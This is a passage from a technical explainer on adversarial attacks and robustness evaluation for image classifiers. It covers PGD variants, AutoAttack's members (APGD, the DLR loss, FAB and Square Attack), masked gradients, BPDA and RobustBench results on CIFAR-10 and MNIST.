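The most direct challenge came from *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Its interval attack computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output over a small region around the current point, moves in the direction in which those bounds rise, and then runs ordinary PGD from there. The bounds describe the network over the whole region, which a gradient at a single point cannot do.

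Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 starts on two images for which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded. PGD found no errors. Its final losses were all small and tightly concentrated, as Mądry and colleagues had reported. The interval attack found more than 50,000 errors from the same number of starts. So PGD's final losses can be tightly concentrated even when much higher losses exist elsewhere in the box.

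These two images were selected to show the difference, but it also appeared across 1,024 test images. On two MNIST networks trained against PGD, the interval attack had success rates of 56.2% and 44.4%, compared with 39.2% and 34.4% for PGD with equal running time. On the network that Mądry and colleagues had released as a public challenge, its success rate was 11.6%, compared with 7.2% for PGD.

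It is debatable whether this refutes the conjecture. Wang and colleagues count their attack as first-order, but it uses the slope of a bound over a region rather than the gradient of the loss at a point. Plain PGD can also catch up with enough computation. On the public leaderboard for the MNIST challenge, PGD with 50 starts of 100 steps lowered accuracy to 89.62%. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD and reached 89.03% with the same amount of computation. With 1,800 starts of 1,000 steps, or up to 1.8 million gradients per image, they reached 88.21%, slightly below the interval attack's 88.42%. For this network, the conjecture may be nearly true if PGD gets almost unlimited restarts, but not when PGD is run as it normally is.

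On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues found that adding more restarts soon stopped making a difference, while changing the objective still did. They explain this with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. The objective is the higher of the two wrong classes' scores minus the correct class's score. It rises towards both ends of the allowed interval, but a wrong class wins at only one end. A search that starts on the other side climbs to the end where the classification is still correct. If the side that leads to the error is narrow, few random starts fall in it. Maximising each wrong class's lead over the correct class separately always finds the error in this example. Antoniou and colleagues mention a related problem, that different random starts can give nearly identical outputs and so lead to similar results.

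Mądry and colleagues also found that the first layer of the MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each of which worked as a threshold. If a pixel is more than ε below the threshold, no change the attacker is allowed to make to it affects the filter's output. This protects the network, but it also makes many gradients zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) suggests that the layer is a response to PGD in particular, and reports a gradient-free attack under which the PGD-trained models did worse than undefended or well-regularised ones. This result doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients, but it shows that a network can resist PGD and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

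### The sign step as an adaptive gradient method

In December 2025, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, related PGD to the adaptive methods that people use to train networks. These methods give each coordinate its own step size, based on its gradients. For any nonzero gradient entry gᵢ,

sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ / √(gᵢ²).

PGD is therefore ordinary projected gradient ascent in which each coordinate's step size is α divided by the size of its current gradient, √(gᵢ²). Replacing gᵢ² with its average over all the steps so far gives AdaGrad, an adaptive optimiser.

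PGD and AdaGrad behave differently when a coordinate gets near a peak. Suppose its gradient is 1 at the first step and −0.1 at the second, because the search has slightly overshot the peak. PGD moves the coordinate back by the full α. AdaGrad divides −0.1 by √((1 + 0.01)/2), about 0.71, and moves it back by only 0.14α. The version Tao and colleagues use also divides α by the square root of the step number, so its steps shrink further over time.

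PGD's scaling discards the steepness of the slope, and with a fixed α the search may never settle, even when there is only one peak. If the objective is −a² and α is 0.25, a search that starts at 0.1 alternates forever between 0.1 and −0.15. AdaGrad has a convergence guarantee for problems with a single peak, and Tao and colleagues prove one for AdaMI, their own attack, which adds momentum. They argue that the loss can be treated as having a single peak because the box is small. That is hard to reconcile with Mądry and colleagues' finding of many separate peaks with lower ground between them. The guarantee also covers only settling on a peak and does not help the search choose the highest one.

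In their experiments, AdaGrad's advantage over PGD was small on the attacked network itself. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on an undefended ResNet-34 at 8/255, and PGD succeeded on 98.7% and AdaGrad on 99.8%. When they tried the same images on a different network, DenseNet-121, the rates were 20.6% and 28.4%. Part of AdaGrad's advantage probably comes from the settings. All the attacks took ten steps of ε/10, so a coordinate that PGD's random start put on the wrong side of x could not reach the opposite edge. Iterated FGSM, which uses the same sign steps but starts at x, succeeded on 99.6% for ResNet-34 and 24.9% for DenseNet-121.

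## AutoAttack: an ensemble without hand-set parameters

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these failures to the fixed step size, which must be tuned for each model, and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when the logits are large. They corrected both faults, added two existing attacks that search in other ways, and named the combination AutoAttack.

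The user sets only the budget ε. The attacks still contain constants, but Croce and Hein used the same values for every dataset and model.

### Auto-PGD

PGD with a fixed step size doesn't adjust the step to the number of iterations available or to whether the loss is still rising. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the step was extremely small, and very small steps gave no better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

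Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with long steps that explore the box and shortens them when progress stalls. Each iteration begins with an ordinary sign step from the current point xₖ, where η is the step size, g the gradient and P the projection onto the box:

z = P( xₖ + η × sign(g) ).

The search then goes most of the way to z and adds part of its previous movement, which is called momentum:

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + 0.75 × (z − xₖ) + 0.25 × (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ).

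The first iteration has no previous movement, so it goes all the way to z.

The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the box, so a coordinate can cross from one edge to the other in one step. Momentum stops the coordinates from simply bouncing between the edges. Suppose ε is 8 and a coordinate's offset from the original image goes from 0 to 8 in the first iteration. If the gradient then changes sign, plain PGD with the same step size would move the offset to −8, while APGD moves it to 8 − 12 + 2 = −2.

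At certain checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later period is three percentage points shorter than the one before it, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step is halved if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the objective.
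2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best objective value has not improved since then.

At iteration 22, for example, the first condition leaves the step size unchanged only if at least 17 of the 22 steps increased the objective. The second condition catches cycles that the first can miss. If a search repeatedly increases the objective for three steps and loses those gains on the fourth, 75% of its steps are increases, but it makes no overall progress.

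Whenever APGD halves the step, it also returns to the best point found so far, because a shorter step makes the search more local. If it halves the step at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step shrinks from 2ε to ε/64.

The two-variable example from the discussion of PGD shows how APGD differs from PGD. The objective was a + 0.5b − 2ab, with both variables between −1 and 1. Starting from (0.2, 0.4) with a step of 0.25, PGD alternated between two points forever. APGD takes the following steps.

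| Iteration | Point (a, b) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.24 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.3, −0.35) | −0.685 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.325) | 0.285 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.75 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 2.5 |

The first two steps lower the objective, but they take the search to a part of the square from which it reaches the best corner. APGD can still end at a peak that isn't the highest. From (−0.5, 0.75) it goes straight to (−1, 1), where the value is 1.5, and stays there, as PGD does.

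Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on four adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images for each network. They gave PGD the same momentum term, seven step sizes and 1,000 iterations. APGD reached a higher loss at every iteration budget from 25 to 1,000. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first because the exploration phase was longer, but it ended higher. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still ranks APGD among the best attacks for the L-infinity norm and adapts it to search for the smallest successful perturbation.

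### Gradients that round to zero

The second fault lies in the objective. Write p for the probabilities that the softmax function computes from the logits z. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is then

−(1 − p_y) × ∇z_y + the sum over wrong classes i of pᵢ × ∇zᵢ.

The first term lowers the logit of the correct class y, and the others raise the logits of the wrong classes. If the classifier is very confident in the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every coefficient is close to 0. The sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so small entries still change the image. But if the computer rounds an entry to exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and the step leaves that colour value unchanged.

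Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, worked out when the rounding happens. They measure confidence by the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. In single precision, the common 32-bit number format, the coefficient of the correct class becomes zero at a margin of about 16.6, because the computer adds a tiny number to 1 and the result rounds back to 1. The coefficients of the wrong classes stay nonzero until a margin of about 88, where the numbers become too small to store.

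Between the two thresholds, an attack still has a direction to follow, but without the term that lowers the correct class's logit. Barron and colleagues, who were studying training, reformulated the loss in a way that preserves this term up to a margin of about 88.

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of (5, 3, 1), where the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the gradient's coefficients are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decision on any image, so its robustness stays the same. But the margin is now 200, and the largest wrong-class probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below what single precision can store. All three coefficients become zero, and PGD cannot move the input.

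An early defence, defensive distillation, inflated the logits in this way. During training, it divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, and the network learns logits about T times larger to compensate. It removes the division when the network is used. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the sum of the logits' absolute values in MNIST networks. The average was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with a temperature of 100.

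An existing attack that changes a limited number of pixels succeeded only 0.45% of the time on the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner changed the attack to use the gradient of the softmax output, found that this gradient vanished, and divided the logits by T to restore it. After this fix and a small change to how it picks pixels, the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images.

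Croce and Hein found the same problem in a much newer model, a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD hardly lowered the model's accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made PGD far more effective.

### The difference of logits ratio

One way to avoid vanishing gradients is to compute the loss directly from the logits, without the softmax function. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven objectives for finding the smallest successful perturbation. A logit difference of this kind found the smallest perturbations, and those found with cross-entropy were about a quarter larger.

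The paper attributes the difference to how much the cross-entropy gradient varies, with an average size of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. That attack adds the objective to a penalty on the perturbation's size, so no single weighting suits both places, a problem that sign steps don't have.

The CW loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient as well. Croce and Hein therefore divide by another logit difference. Let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on be the logits from highest to lowest. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

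DLR = −( z_y − highest wrong logit ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

For the logits (5, 3, 1), the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, and the gradient with respect to the image doesn't change either. Adding a constant to every logit also makes no difference.

The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive when it is wrong. While the classifier is right, the attack can raise the loss by bringing the second-highest logit closer to the highest or, because of the denominator, by pushing the third-highest further below the highest. If the third logit in the example falls from 1 to −3, the loss rises from −0.5 to −0.25, although the correct class leads by as much as before.

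For a targeted attack on class t, Croce and Hein use

targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 ).

The targeted loss needs a different denominator. With the original one, the numerator and denominator would be equal when the attack targets the third-ranked class, and the loss would be stuck at −1. With the new denominator, logits of (5, 3, 1, −1) give a targeted loss of −0.4 for the second class and −0.8 for the third.

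The ordinary form needs at least three classes and the targeted form at least four, so neither works for a binary classifier.

Croce and Hein then measured how much each correction contributes. They attacked 43 deterministic models with APGD and with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). Every attack used 100 iterations and five starts. The table shows the average robust accuracy under APGD and under the PGD version that was most often the best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

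| Objective | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the objective lowers average accuracy under attack more than adapting the step size does. With APGD, replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowers it by about 5.5 percentage points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowers it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The effect varies widely between models. One model accounts for roughly two of the 5.5 points, because its accuracy is about 89% with cross-entropy and less than 1% with DLR.

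The adaptive step is also more reliable than its average results alone would show. APGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. This comparison favours PGD, because nobody knows in advance which of the six will be best. Most of the models on which APGD did worse had masked gradients, and there a constant step of 2ε did best. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such a long step works as a kind of informed random search.

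DLR is sometimes a weaker objective than cross-entropy. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares several objectives using 100-step PGD under identical settings. On the paper's 15 L-infinity models for CIFAR-10, DLR left lower accuracy than cross-entropy on 11, the same accuracy on one and higher accuracy on three. DLR was slightly weaker than cross-entropy on all five MNIST models. On the classifier by Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy, 45.10% under DLR and 40.07% under CW.

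Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before every step. The simplest version divides them by the gap between the two highest logits, so (5, 3, 1) and (500, 300, 100) both become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5). Their own version also adjusts the scale to the current logits, and it left the same classifier with 40.12% accuracy. So cross-entropy works well as an objective when the logits are scaled appropriately.

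### FAB: looking for the nearest boundary

APGD looks for the worst point in a box of fixed size, while the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) bases FAB on the same linear approximation as FGSM.

Take a wrong class, and let d be the correct class's lead over it in logits. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the two logits. FGSM predicts that a perturbation of size ε can reduce the lead by ε × ‖g‖₁. FAB turns this around and asks which ε would reduce the lead to zero. The answer is

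distance to the boundary = d / ‖g‖₁.

With a lead of 0.8 and a gradient norm of 40, the distance is 0.8/40 = 0.02, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both the lead and the gradient norm by 100, so the distance is still 0.02. Croce and Hein prove that the whole attack gives the same result after any such rescaling.

The boundary of a real network is curved, so FAB has to repeat the calculation:

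1. Approximate the boundary by a flat surface, using the logits and gradients at the current point. If there are several wrong classes to consider, choose the one whose boundary seems closest.
2. Find the nearest point on this surface to the current point, and the nearest point on it to the original image, keeping all colour values valid.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, going slightly past the surface to make an error more likely.
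4. If the classifier is now wrong, save the point if it is the closest error so far. Then go 10% of the way back towards the original image and continue from there.

After its last iteration, FAB takes the closest misclassified image it has found and tries three times to find a closer one on the straight line between that image and the original.

The weights in the third step depend on the two distances. When the current point is near the boundary, the flat approximation is accurate there, so FAB stays close to that point. As the current point gets further from the boundary, the original image has more influence, up to a fixed limit. This pull toward the original is the main difference from DeepFool, an earlier attack that moves toward the nearest boundary with nothing to keep it close to the original. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, adding the pull lowered robust accuracy compared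 with DeepFool.

FAB has no step size to tune, and one run gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation budget ε, because a misclassified point found at a distance of 0.02 counts as a success for every ε of 0.02 or more. PGD needs a separate run for each ε.

### Square Attack: searching without gradients

FAB avoids the scaling problem but still needs useful gradients. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) doesn't use gradients. It sends images to the classifier and reads the scores for all classes. This makes it a black-box attack, so AutoAttack is not purely white-box.

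The method is random search. It proposes a random change and keeps it only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class. How well the search works depends almost entirely on how it chooses the changes to propose.

Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful L-infinity perturbations usually change every colour value by the full ε, up or down, so their search only tries corners of the box, except where clipping limits a value. It starts by shifting the colours of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes at random by ε or −ε, because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns.

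Each proposal then picks a square at a random position. For each of the three colour channels, it adds either 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square and clips the result to the box. If it adds 2ε, a value at −ε moves to ε and a value already at ε stays there. Within each channel, all values in the square therefore end at the same edge of the box. The attack uses squares because convolutional filters also process square patches of an image.

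The squares shrink as the search goes on, much as APGD's steps do. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, and this share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, the side of the square falls from 29 pixels to 4. The search stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

The box of allowed perturbations around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 corners, and AutoAttack lets Square Attack try 5,000 of them. This is often enough to fool a network, which shows that the networks' weak points include large, simple patterns that a search can find without the gradient of the loss.

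### Combining the four attacks

The standard version of AutoAttack runs its members in this order.

| Member | Access | What it searches for | Search length per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | White-box | Highest loss in the box | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | White-box | Highest targeted loss in the box | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| Targeted FAB | White-box | Smallest change that causes an error | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
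| Square Attack | Black-box | Smallest lead for the correct class | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On a dataset with ten classes, they include every wrong class. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, fixing the number at nine also keeps FAB's computation manageable, since its untargeted version needs the gradients of every class at each iteration.

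Croce and Hein chose targeted attacks after comparing them with untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of APGD with DLR gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, by more than 12 points for one model. This fits Gowal and colleagues' earlier finding that pursuing each wrong class separately finds errors that a joint objective misses. The comparison slightly favors the targeted version, which had nine runs per image while the untargeted one had five. On MNIST the untargeted version usually did better, but Square Attack was stronger than both.

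AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if none of its four attacks finds a perturbation within the budget that makes the classifier misclassify it. Once one attack succeeds, the image counts as broken and doesn't need to go through the remaining attacks.

This rule can give a lower accuracy than the best single attack, because attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. On one of the CIFAR-10 models by Wang and Zhang (2019), accuracy was 33.61% under targeted APGD, 31.19% under FAB and more than 59% under each of the other two attacks. With all four attacks combined, it was 29.35%.

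The last two members, FAB and Square Attack, contribute little on most adversarially trained models. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, attacked three of these models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the two attacks together raised the success rate by at most about 0.2 percentage points. On a fourth model, whose defence relies on masked gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5% in one configuration, while FAB added nothing.

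Because of such results, some people omit attacks from the ensemble. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as much less effective on the models it tests. Under the worst-case rule, omitting an attack can raise the reported robust accuracy but not lower it. Omitting FAB is therefore harmless for models on which it adds nothing, but nobody can know whether a new defence is such a model without running FAB on it.

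### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences. They used the original networks when available and otherwise retrained them with the published code. Of these, 43 were trained to resist L-infinity perturbations and six to resist L2 perturbations.

AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The largest difference was for an MNIST model, whose robust accuracy fell from the published 64.25% to 0.00%. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave 52.84%, while the original paper reported 52.81% using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

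Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but a difference of 30 points means that the original evaluation failed.

The accuracies of four of the models show how differently the members can perform.

| Model | Unaltered images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
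| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020), CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The three white-box attacks gave nearly the same result on the first model. On the MNIST network, Square Attack did better than all three, using at most 5,000 queries and no gradients. Many of this network's gradients are zero, so a search without gradients has an advantage.

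Pang and colleagues trained their model with a loss other than the usual cross-entropy. An evaluator who ran only APGD with cross-entropy would have measured 89.48% accuracy under attack and concluded that the model was highly robust. APGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced accuracy to 0%.

The defence by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to how it changes nearby. FAB found no adversarial examples, so its figure is the accuracy on unaltered images. Both forms of APGD did better but still overestimated the robustness. Square Attack was the strongest member, but its 5,000 queries were too few. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, compared with 18.50% for AutoAttack.

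That result also shows the limit of an ensemble with fixed settings, since attacks designed for one defence can reduce its accuracy further than AutoAttack does. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

The targeted form of APGD would be the safest member to run alone. It gave lower accuracy than the published figure for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. At worst it was about 12 points behind the best member, while each of the others was more than 58 points behind on some model.

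### Defences that use randomness

Some defences add a random component, such as noise, so the same image can get different answers on different runs. One gradient is then an unreliable guide, and one wrong answer may be luck. Croce and Hein changed the ensemble in several ways for these models:

- APGD averages 20 gradients computed at the same point before each step, a technique known as expectation over transformation. It uses the untargeted forms of both losses.
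- Square Attack accepts a change only if the objective improves on average over 20 evaluations, and it stops after 1,000 iterations because each one takes longer.
- FAB drops out. It returns points very close to the boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct answer.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein classified each perturbed image five times and averaged the results. All nine evaluations gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, seven by more than 10 percentage points and three by more than 25. Robust accuracy for one defence by Yang and colleagues (2019) fell from 40.8% to 18.2%.

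APGD with cross-entropy was the strongest attack in the ensemble on randomized models, although it had the worst single failure on deterministic ones. Cross-entropy loss keeps rising as the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls, so the attack keeps changing the image after it is first misclassified. The resulting images lie further beyond the decision boundary, where randomness is less likely to undo the error.

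Repeated evaluation also matters when the ensemble decides which perturbations to keep. Buntender notes in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the code, that AutoAttack's default selection evaluates each image only once, so a chance misclassification can count as a success and end the search too early. The modified version evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one on which the model is least accurate. This raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points on classifiers that first clean the input with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

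## How strong and how costly each attack is

AutoAttack usually lowers a model's accuracy more than PGD, and PGD lowers it more than FGSM. But AutoAttack can take thousands of times as much computation as FGSM, so a strength figure means little without the amount of computation used. When attacks share an objective, their strength can be measured by the value of the objective they reach. Robust accuracy is a more common measure because it also works for attacks with different objectives, such as cross-entropy and DLR.

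An attack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because it may miss a successful perturbation. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving, image by image, that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. For one CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench reports a certified lower bound of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies between the two. For an MNIST network with the same kind of training, Croce and Hein report bounds of 93.32% and 93.96%.

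Both networks were trained specifically to make the proofs possible, and the CIFAR-10 network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and colleagues point out that without such training, the proven lower bound on accuracy under attack is often far below the true figure. For most networks, the best available estimate is therefore the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced.

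### One network under different attacks

The usual test case is the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. In their paper, it correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% of images attacked with FGSM, 50.0% of those attacked with seven-step PGD and 45.8% of those attacked with 20-step PGD.

AutoAttack's 44.04% almost certainly comes from a different checkpoint, meaning a different saved set of weights. In *cifar10 challenge*, the page of a public attack contest, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) list 47.04% for 20-step PGD on the network they released. Croce and Hein give the same 47.04% as the published figure for the network they attacked. On that network, AutoAttack improved on 20-step PGD by 3.0 points, not the 1.8 points that comparing different checkpoints would give.

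These are the results for the released network at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Most gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.14% |
| FGSM | 1 | 55.55% |
| Square Attack | 0, but 5,000 queries | 53.10% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, ten restarts | 200 | 45.21% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 44.75% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 900 | 44.28% |
| AutoAttack | About 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | 44.04% |

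The first gradient has by far the largest effect. FGSM, which uses only one, lowers accuracy by about 32 points, 20-step PGD lowers it by another 8.5, and AutoAttack by only three more. How a search uses its gradients also matters, since APGD with 100 gradients did better than PGD with 200.

The best loss for an attack can depend on the number of steps. With FGSM, which takes one step, the CW loss reduced accuracy to 54.92%, slightly lower than cross-entropy did. With 20-step PGD, CW reduced accuracy to 47.76%, and cross-entropy reduced it further.

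The gradient attacks in the table have full access to the network. Mądry and colleagues also computed perturbations on other networks and tested them on their own network. Perturbations from an ordinarily trained copy barely lowered accuracy, leaving it at 85.6% with FGSM and 86.0% with seven-step PGD. Those from a separate adversarially trained copy lowered it to 67.0% and 64.2%, respectively. PGD's advantage over FGSM therefore shrinks or disappears when the attacker cannot compute gradients on the network itself.

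This network is no longer much use for ranking the strongest attacks, because by 2021 the best two on its public leaderboard were only 0.03 points apart. Croce and colleagues recommend testing new attacks on many models, partly because repeated testing on the same one or two encourages attacks that work well only on those models.

### Computation per image

*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) counts a gradient step, with its forward and backward pass, as about two ordinary predictions. By this count, FGSM takes about as much computation as two predictions, and 20-step PGD about as much as 40.

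For an image that survives all of AutoAttack, the same count gives:

- 2,000 predictions for APGD, which takes 100 steps with cross-entropy and 900 with targeted DLR.
- At least 1,800 for FAB, which also takes 900 steps. Its steps cost more than APGD's.
- 5,000 for Square Attack, which uses only forward passes.

The total is at least 8,800 predictions, or 220 times the cost of 20-step PGD and 4,400 times the cost of FGSM.

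Most evaluations take less computation than this per image, because AutoAttack skips the remaining attacks once one succeeds. On the released network, about 87% of the images enter the first attack and fewer than 45% enter each later one, so the average is roughly 4,000 predictions per image.

The total running time therefore rises with the model's robustness. Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on a single V100 graphics processor. A CIFAR-10 network with 62.82% robust accuracy took 11.8 hours, while a somewhat deeper CIFAR-100 network with 28.84% took 6.6 hours. They ran each evaluation with four random seeds, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.018 points, so repeating the whole ensemble would change the result very little.

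### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

Extra steps do not help if the gradients are zero or misleading. Large logits, single-step training and the design of a defence can all cause this. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. The values 0.33 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow. But a change of 0.031, which is within the usual budget, can still raise 0.34 enough to round to 0.4.

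Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called such failures "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. In one of their remedies, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's output but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. A function that returns its input unchanged is often close enough.

BPDA requires the attacker to know which part of the network to replace and what to replace it with. This makes it an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or adjusted for a particular defence. Even a developer's own adaptive attack may not reveal a defence's weaknesses. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and broke many of them with new ones.

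AutoAttack makes no such adjustments, so RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence that it cannot test reliably:

- **Networks with zero gradients.** These need either gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or a version of BPDA chosen for the particular defence.
- **Networks with random components.** Averaging several gradients is not always enough, and robust accuracy has a different meaning when predictions vary between runs.
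- **Networks that solve an optimisation problem for every input.** Computing gradients through the solver is very difficult or expensive, and attackers usually have to write special objectives.

Croce and colleagues argue that these designs often hinder the attack without making the network much more robust. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since randomness, for example, can improve robustness and help with certification. They intend to relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists.

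### What AutoAttack misses on permitted models

AutoAttack can overstate robustness even on models that meet these rules. RobustBench lists several networks that add a component to an existing robust network. One component, MeanSparse, suppresses small deviations of a feature from its average value. Another, a neural ODE block, computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table compares the networks with and without these components, using figures from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100.

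| Dataset and base network | Added component | AutoAttack, base network | AutoAttack, with component | Adapted attack, with component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | Neural ODE | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | MeanSparse | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

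The component seems to improve robustness by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but under the adapted attack all four networks do worse than their base networks did under AutoAttack. The adapted attack on MeanSparse was APGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE, adding perturbations computed on the base network to AutoAttack's own was enough.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the base networks were not tested with an adapted attack. But AutoAttack's figures seem to be fairly tight for conventional networks like these. On 11 such CIFAR-10 entries, the developers combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class separately, and robust accuracy fell by 0.01 to 0.13 points.

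RobustBench shows a warning that a result may be unreliable when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, because a search without gradients should not normally find much that they missed. The model by Xiao and colleagues, on which Square Attack was the strongest attack in AutoAttack, triggers this warning. Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered the model's accuracy to 7.40%, and RobustBench mentions an adaptive attack that reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same defence.

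But the warning misses some cases. The leaderboard does not mark the AutoAttack results for MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 as unreliable, although they were more than two points too high.

### The leaderboard in 2026

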